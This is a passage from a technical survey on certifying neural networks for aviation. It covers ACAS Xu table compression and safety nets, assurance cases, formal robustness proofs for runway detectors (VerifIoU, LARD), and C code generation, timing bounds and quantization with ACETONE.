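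Boniol and colleagues go much further in this direction. They write the position of a grid point as 30 bits and build a binary decision diagram, a chart that tests the bits one at a time until it reaches an answer. Where two branches would continue identically, the diagram keeps one copy. Neighbouring points usually share an advisory, so numbering the grid to make neighbours differ in only one bit produces more identical branches. Reordering the tests nearly halved one diagram, from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The five tables, covering all values of τ, then fit in about 12 MB with every advisory unchanged.

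For an encounter with one intruder, this removes most of the reason for using a network. It does not help with several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu then combines the scores for each intruder and the diagrams contain no scores. A network does output scores, but the box property concerns only which advisory has the lowest score, so the 2021 and 2023 proofs don't cover several intruders either.

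### The assurance case

Damour and colleagues also wrote out the argument an applicant could present to an authority. Their assurance case has 120 elements and follows a notation from RESSAC, a European research project. In this notation, explicit reasoning links a claim to its evidence, and a "backing" explains why that reasoning is reliable. A "defeater" records a circumstance in which the conclusion could be false. The published part focuses on three claims.

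| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| The requirements on the networks and the safety net are right | The table defines correct behaviour, so each part must reproduce it and the switch must choose the right part |
| Developers have found and dealt with every situation in which the network is not robust | Box-by-box proofs, with the safety net covering the boxes that fail |
| The finished subsystem does what its users need | Simulated encounters that compare the network design with the table design |

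In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, again including Pagetti, turned this into reusable patterns matched to the coming standard for machine learning in aviation. They warn that they relied on their own interpretation of a draft, and that parts of the argument may have to change once the standard is final.

The defeater attached to the third claim is that agreement with standardized data may not be enough to demonstrate conformity. Damour and colleagues argue that nobody can trace a network's behaviour back to its requirements, so the properties they proved might be incomplete. They add the simulations for that reason, though they grant that agreement with the table might seem enough because authorities recognize it.

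### Whether agreement is enough

If the controller gave the table's advisory for every input, an encounter would unfold identically under either design, and anything established about the table in closed loop would also hold for the controller without further analysis.

The box property is weaker than exact agreement with the table. On a border box, the network may give "weak left" at a corner where the table has "clear of conflict", as long as another corner has "weak left". One such difference sends the aircraft along another path, so the next advisory applies to a different encounter. Damour and colleagues write that their system's outputs will be exactly those of the table, but they prove this only for the 87% of boxes without a border.

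Even the correct advisory between grid points is open to interpretation. Boniol and colleagues describe a system that uses the nearest grid point. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* instead describes interpolation, in which the score at an intermediate point is a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points. The following example has two neighbouring grid points and three advisories.

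| | Left point | Midpoint | Right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Score of B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Score of C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lowest score wins, so A wins on the left, B on the right and C in the middle. If the corners alone decide which outputs are acceptable, a network that gives C at the midpoint fails, even though C matches the interpolated table, and a network that gives A there passes.

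The fixed speeds in the 2021 study leave a more obvious gap. Damour and colleagues chose 438 and 414 ft/s as the worst case in most situations, reasoning that decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. This reasoning does not apply to faster intruders. When Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude with the original networks, every collision involved an intruder flying at more than 927 ft/s. The five-variable proofs of 2023 close this gap for τ = 0, but they do not cover converging altitudes, where Bak and Tran also found collisions.

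Boniol and colleagues checked the table against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had proposed for the networks, and 10 of the 46 checks failed. They confirmed each violation in the original table. These violations aren't necessarily dangerous. For example, one property concerns a distant, much slower intruder, where a needless turn is mostly a nuisance. Katz and colleagues had also stated that property as a limit on a score. The diagrams used by Boniol and colleagues contain no scores, so they must have tested a different version. Several other properties were originally meant for a single network, not a whole table.

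Still, the result gives the defeater some support. Either the properties or the table must be wrong, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which should count as the ground truth. The simulations in the assurance case can't settle this, because comparing two designs doesn't reveal a fault they share. Agreement with the table is good evidence that compression has introduced no new errors, but an applicant needs separate evidence that the table was safe to begin with.

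### An open version from Germany

The Toulouse team never released its implementation, but anyone can download and rebuild the safety nets that Christensen and colleagues at DLR published in August 2026 for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the two simplified systems from Stanford. Their program, which uses no verification tool, runs each network at every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the controller rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored advisory for that point if there is one and runs the network if there isn't.

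Christensen and colleagues spent much of the study searching for the smallest combination of network and exceptions. They varied the number and width of the layers and the non-linear function, and trained each version five times. Plain ReLU networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units did best. Training only on the winning advisory, instead of on all the scores, reduced the exceptions for VerticalCAS by at least a factor of ten, particularly in small networks. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tested only one network, which was much wider.

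| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| For comparison: one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues describe the totals as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude and slightly more than one, but these are relative to the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, a much larger system. A plain list of advisories for the same grid points, shown in the last row of the table, is a fairer comparison and would be smaller than either safety net. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would bring VerticalCAS down to about 20 MiB (1 MiB is about 1.05 MB), which would make it slightly smaller than the one-byte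 list.

They also match the design to 11 objectives in EASA's guidance. One requires a bound on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. Statistical theory gives only loose bounds for large networks, but here the bound is zero because the program has checked every permitted input.

That zero applies only at grid points, so the German controller rounds its measurements to the nearest one. A box proof covers every real-valued input inside the box, so the controller can pass its measurements straight to the network. Bak and Tran point out that a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which makes it easier to analyse. But this approach relies on rounding being harmless. The HorizontalCAS grid has a direction every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 5,000 ft, that is a sideways error of about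 390 ft, and a near mid-air collision means a separation of less than 500 ft.

Christensen and colleagues leave the extension from points to intervals for later work. They also caution against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a real product. A comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, about 22,000 times as many as for HorizontalCAS.

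## Robustness of runway detectors and fidelity of the embedded code

An engineer can check the ACAS Xu networks box by box because they have only five inputs. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million inputs, so nobody could write a table with the right answer for every image. "Runway" also has no formal definition that a solver could use. Engineers have only sample images with the runway's position marked.

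Proofs about runway detectors therefore concern local robustness. An engineer takes one sample image, specifies a kind of change and its maximum size, and tries to prove that the network's output stays acceptable under every such change. The proof does not apply to an image taken a second later or to any change the engineer did not specify, such as rain on the lens.

Runway detectors are difficult to verify formally. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) calls for more research before formal methods can handle networks with so many inputs, and ONERA still described runway detection as a challenge for these methods in its internship notice for 2025. Cohen (2023), in *PhD lightning talk*, presented a doctorate on this problem, with two supervisors from ONERA and two from Airbus.

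### The landing task and its images

ANITI divides vision-based landing into three stages. In the first, a neural network draws a rectangle around the runway. In the second, another network finds the runway's corners and other features inside that rectangle. The third stage computes the aircraft's position from these features. Cohen's work deals with the first network.

The sample images come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset that researchers from Airbus, ONERA and other Toulouse organisations released in 2023. Its training set has synthetic images of 33 runways. The test set has synthetic images of 79 runways and real landing footage of 38. LARD also specifies the positions and angles from which a detector should recognise a runway, so an applicant knows which conditions to sample from.

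The first version of the LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) extended it in *LARD 2.0* to 260 large airports and about 110,000 images. They rendered the same aircraft positions with three virtual globes, such as Google Earth, and two flight simulators. The positions run from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold and up to 3 degrees to either side. An error of a few metres in a runway corner would make a label useless, so they corrected the runway coordinates separately for each of the five sources.

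They also trained standard detectors as a baseline. A YOLOv8 network scored an average precision of 0.97 out of 1 when detections needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and 0.81 when they needed 0.75. Average precision penalises both missed runways and false detections. Networks trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did poorly on the other four sources, which suggests that detectors trained on synthetic images may do poorly with a real camera. The new images all show good weather, and none come from a camera on an aircraft.

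### From the edges of a rectangle to its overlap

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues from ONERA and Airbus published VerifIoU, first called IBP IoU, a method for proving that a detector's rectangle stays close enough to the true one. An existing verification tool first bounds the four edges of the predicted rectangle over all permitted changes to the image. VerifIoU then converts those bounds into a lower bound on the IoU.

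For the first step, a tool can carry its formulas through the network in either direction. Working forwards, it keeps a formula for every unit, with a coefficient for every pixel, which becomes unmanageable for large images. Working backwards, as DeepPoly does, it starts from the outputs and needs formulas only for them. According to slides from ANITI (2024), the backward direction is more accurate but poorly suited to networks with large outputs. It suits a runway detector well, because the detector has many inputs and only four outputs. Decomon, an Airbus library used by the company's business units, offers this kind of analysis for networks trained in Keras, a common framework.

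The second step is harder than it looks. Let G be the area of the true rectangle, P the area of the predicted one and I the area they share. Then

IoU = I / (P + G − I).

Suppose the true rectangle is the square [0, 10] by [0, 10], and each predicted edge may be off by 1 in either direction. Applying interval arithmetic to each operation gives the following.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
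| Predicted width and height | 8 | 12 |
| Predicted area, P | 64 | 144 |
| Shared width and height | 8 | 10 |
| Shared area, I | 64 | 100 |
| Union, P + 100 − I | 64 | 180 |
| IoU | 64/180 = 0.36 | 100/64 = 1.56 |

The upper bound is useless, because IoU can't exceed 1. The lower bound is too low to prove an IoU of 0.5, a common threshold for a correct detection. It combines a shared area of 64, which requires the predicted square to shrink, with a predicted area of 144, which requires it to grow. Interval arithmetic failed to account for a shared variable in the same way in the toy network.

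VerifIoU instead relies on the fact that, when one edge moves and the other three stay fixed, the IoU never rises as the moving edge gets farther from the true edge in either direction. The minimum must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rectangles to check. In the example, the worst is the square [1, 9] by [1, 9], with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. The largest square gives 100/144 = 0.69, and a square shifted diagonally gives 81/119 = 0.68. The IoU is therefore always at least 0.64, which proves that it meets the 0.5 threshold.

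The 16 checks give the exact minimum for the given edge intervals, though those intervals are over-approximations. Rossetti (2026) explains in *VerifIoU* that the bound also drops to zero if the intervals are so wide that the left edge could lie to the right of the right edge.

### How much noise the proofs allow

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on networks that locate handwritten digits and on a small runway detector, which they call a toy model. They considered independent noise in every pixel, a brightness shift common to all pixels, and a contrast change that scales all pixels together. The first version of the study gives these shares of runway images with a proved IoU of at least 0.5. In both columns, the first step uses CROWN, a backward method.

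| Change | Size | Interval arithmetic | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

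The tighter bound clearly helps and adds almost no computing time, because the first step takes nearly all of it. The method used in the first step also affects precision. With plain interval arithmetic through the layers, the team could not prove the property for any image. With a faster hybrid of interval arithmetic and CROWN, they proved it for 8.3% of the runway images at the smallest noise level, compared with 97.2% for CROWN alone.

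The samples are small. Every noise and brightness rate in the table is a multiple of 1/36, so these rates probably come from 36 images. The contrast rates are consistent with a sample of 97 images.

The permitted changes are small too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004. The noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of that step, so a camera could not record it. The brightness changes amount to one or two steps. Haze, a low sun and other real differences between landings change the image far more.

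Cohen and colleagues also tested the detector on images from one landing approach, with a brightness change of 0.002. The proved lower bound on the IoU was lowest when the aircraft was far away, and fell to 0.34 in one image. They interpret this as a design flaw in the toy model, and propose either a fallback system or training that takes the bounds into account. But the low bound may come only from the over-approximation. They leave open how far away a detector should already be stable, and with what threshold. An applicant would have to settle both before claiming anything about the whole approach.

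To get closer to a claim about the whole system, the team combined its result with one by Kouvaros and colleagues, who had verified a network for the second stage. The first-stage proofs held for every sample image up to noise of 0.0002, but the second-stage proofs did so only up to 0.00000001. The combined system is therefore proven only up to the smaller figure, which is 20,000 times less noise than for the detector alone. Cohen and colleagues call this combination naive. The second-stage proofs also cover only noise on a fixed crop, whereas in the full system the image is cropped to the first network's rectangle, and a rectangle with an IoU of 0.5 could cut off much of the runway.

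The method also does not account for movement of the aircraft. It keeps the true rectangle fixed while the image changes, which is reasonable for changes in noise or brightness. But if the camera tilts, the runway moves in the image and the true rectangle has to move with it. Rossetti points out that a proof would then have to track both rectangles together, and that an upright rectangle fits a tilted runway badly.

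### Larger detectors

In *Formal Verification of Object Detection*, Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024) independently defined the problem in a similar way. The researchers, from Bar-Ilan University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, include Guy Katz, a developer of Reluplex. They wanted to reuse verifiers built for image classifiers. One of their two approaches adds operations such as the IoU calculation to the network as extra layers, so that an ordinary verifier can analyse the detector and the property together.

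Raviv and colleagues used Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which combines backward bounds with case splitting. It can therefore return an image on which the detector fails, whereas VerifIoU on its own leaves an unproved image undecided. They report that their approach handles larger models than Cohen's. They also treat wrong labels, missed objects and false detections as separate failures. Missing a runway and detecting one that is not there are different hazards for an aircraft, and a bound on one rectangle's overlap does not fully cover either.

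Other researchers have since proved IoU bounds for realistic detectors (versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3), but only for images with a single object. A full detector proposes many overlapping rectangles and then discards the weaker ones, a step called non-maximum suppression that Cohen and colleagues left for later. The single-object restriction is more limiting for LARD 2.0, since most of its airports have several runways.

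Researchers from the two groups, including Boumazouza, Cohen and Katz, also worked together to apply formal verification to an image classifier that Airbus is developing for taxiing. Verifying a classifier only requires showing that its label stays correct, so the IoU problem doesn't arise.

### From the trained network to C code

All these proofs concern a mathematical description of a network, but an aircraft runs a program, and two programs for the same network can give different results. For example, training frameworks differ in how they handle the edges of an image. Even when the operations match, a computer rounds after each one, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

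*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced a generator that turns a trained network into C code for certification. The code must keep the network's behaviour, be traceable to its description and have a running time that an analyst can bound. ONERA has published the generator as open-source software.

The team checks fidelity by testing. For an early prototype, published in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), the researchers compared the C code with Keras on 100 network designs, using 1,000 inputs for each. They chose code review and tests over a proof assistant, which other researchers had used for a compiler, because DO-178C accepts review and tests. They found no difference for one ACAS Xu design with layers of 50 units. For another, with layers of up to 128 units, the largest difference was 0.0046, which surprised them.

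That difference may not be serious. Keras2C, a generator from another team, differed from Keras by almost the same amount, so a fault in the ONERA code is unlikely. The Keras2C difference is 19 times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers in the range 2,048 to 4,096, which is about 0.00024. If the scores were in the thousands, as many in the lookup table are, 0.0046 would be an error of one or two parts in a million. ANITI later reported differences of the order of 10⁻⁶ for ACETONE.

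An error of less than a millionth can change the advisory when two scores are almost equal. Suppose the verified network gives "weak left" a score of 0.2000000 and "clear of conflict" 0.2000010. The lower score wins, so the advisory is "weak left". If the C code computes the first score 0.0000008 too high and the second 0.0000008 too low, they become 0.2000008 and 0.2000002, and the drone flies straight on. Similarly, the LARD 2.0 benchmark counts a runway detection only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.5, so a rounding error could cause a borderline detection not to count. Moving a rectangle by a millionth of a pixel, however, hardly affects the IoU.

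The remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property, that the chosen advisory's score leads by more than 2e. If no score can be off by more than e, the code is then guaranteed to pick the same advisory as the verified network. But e must be a proved bound, and 10⁻⁶ is only a difference the team observed in tests. An applicant could instead repeat every verification step on the implemented program or copy the training framework's operations exactly, though copying them would be expensive and would apply to only one version of the framework.

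### Bounding the running time

ACAS Xu needs an advisory every second, so engineers must know the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take. De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues computed it with OTAWA, an analysis tool from IRIT. They compared ACETONE with Keras2C and with uTVM, another code generator, on an ACAS Xu network and on LeNet-5 and CifarNet, two small image classifiers. ANITI gives the results, shown here in millions of cycles.

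| Generator | Figure | ACAS Xu | LeNet-5 | CifarNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | measured | 0.53 | 12.2 | 233 |
| | bound | 6.1 | 166 | 3,019 |
| Keras2C | measured | 1.10 | 25.8 | 642 |
| | bound | 36.8 | 1,160 | 97,959 |
| uTVM | measured | 0.68 | 10.2 | 194 |
| | bound | 6.8 | 113 | 3,216 |

On CifarNet, Keras2C's measured execution time was 2.8 times that of ACETONE, but its worst-case execution time bound was 32 times higher. Most of that gap arises because Keras2C generates code that calls layers through function pointers. OTAWA can't determine which layer a call refers to, so it assumes the slowest layer of that type every time. ACETONE generates a separate loop for each layer. ACETONE has no clear advantage over uTVM, which ran faster on both image networks and had the lower bound on LeNet-5.

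The measurements come from an ARM Cortex-A15, but OTAWA had no model of that processor, so the bounds apply to a simpler ARM chip. The bounds show that a tool can analyse the code, but an applicant would need a bound for the processor in the aircraft.

Image networks also need far more computing. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) computed a bound of 29 billion cycles for a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, or 29 seconds per image at a billion cycles per second. They therefore extended ACETONE to spread layers over several cores. A fixed schedule assigns each layer to a core before the program runs, and cores wait for each other's data at set points. The code for each layer stays the same, which preserves the properties that certification needs.

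On four cores the bound fell by only 8%. It fell by 46% in the parallel branches in the middle of the network, but two early layers that each depend on the one before account for 83% of the total. Measurements on the real processor also showed an 8% gain overall, and 31% in the branches.

Using several cores also makes the timing harder to guarantee, because they compete for the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not study this interference precisely and add a safety margin instead. In one of their ten measurements, one layer took much longer than in the other nine, and a worst-case bound has to cover such delays.

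### Networks with smaller numbers

Quantization, a common way to save memory and time, stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers. If weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to 256 evenly spaced values, each can change by up to 0.004. In a unit with 50 inputs between 0 and 1, those changes could add up to 0.2, far more than the rounding errors of ACETONE. A property proved for the original network therefore can't be assumed to hold for the quantized one unless it holds with a very wide margin.

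In the 2021 tests, the C code and Keras agreed exactly on an integer network, because adding integers involves no rounding. Verifying the quantized network directly would therefore make it easier to show that the code matches the verified network. However, the verification itself would be harder, because rescaling the numbers between layers introduces rounding steps that solvers built for ReLU networks do not handle. Another approach is to compute how large a disturbance can be before a property fails, then choose a number format whose errors stay below that limit. ANITI's plans include training and quantization methods that take verification into account from the start, so that the network engineers verify is the one used in flight.
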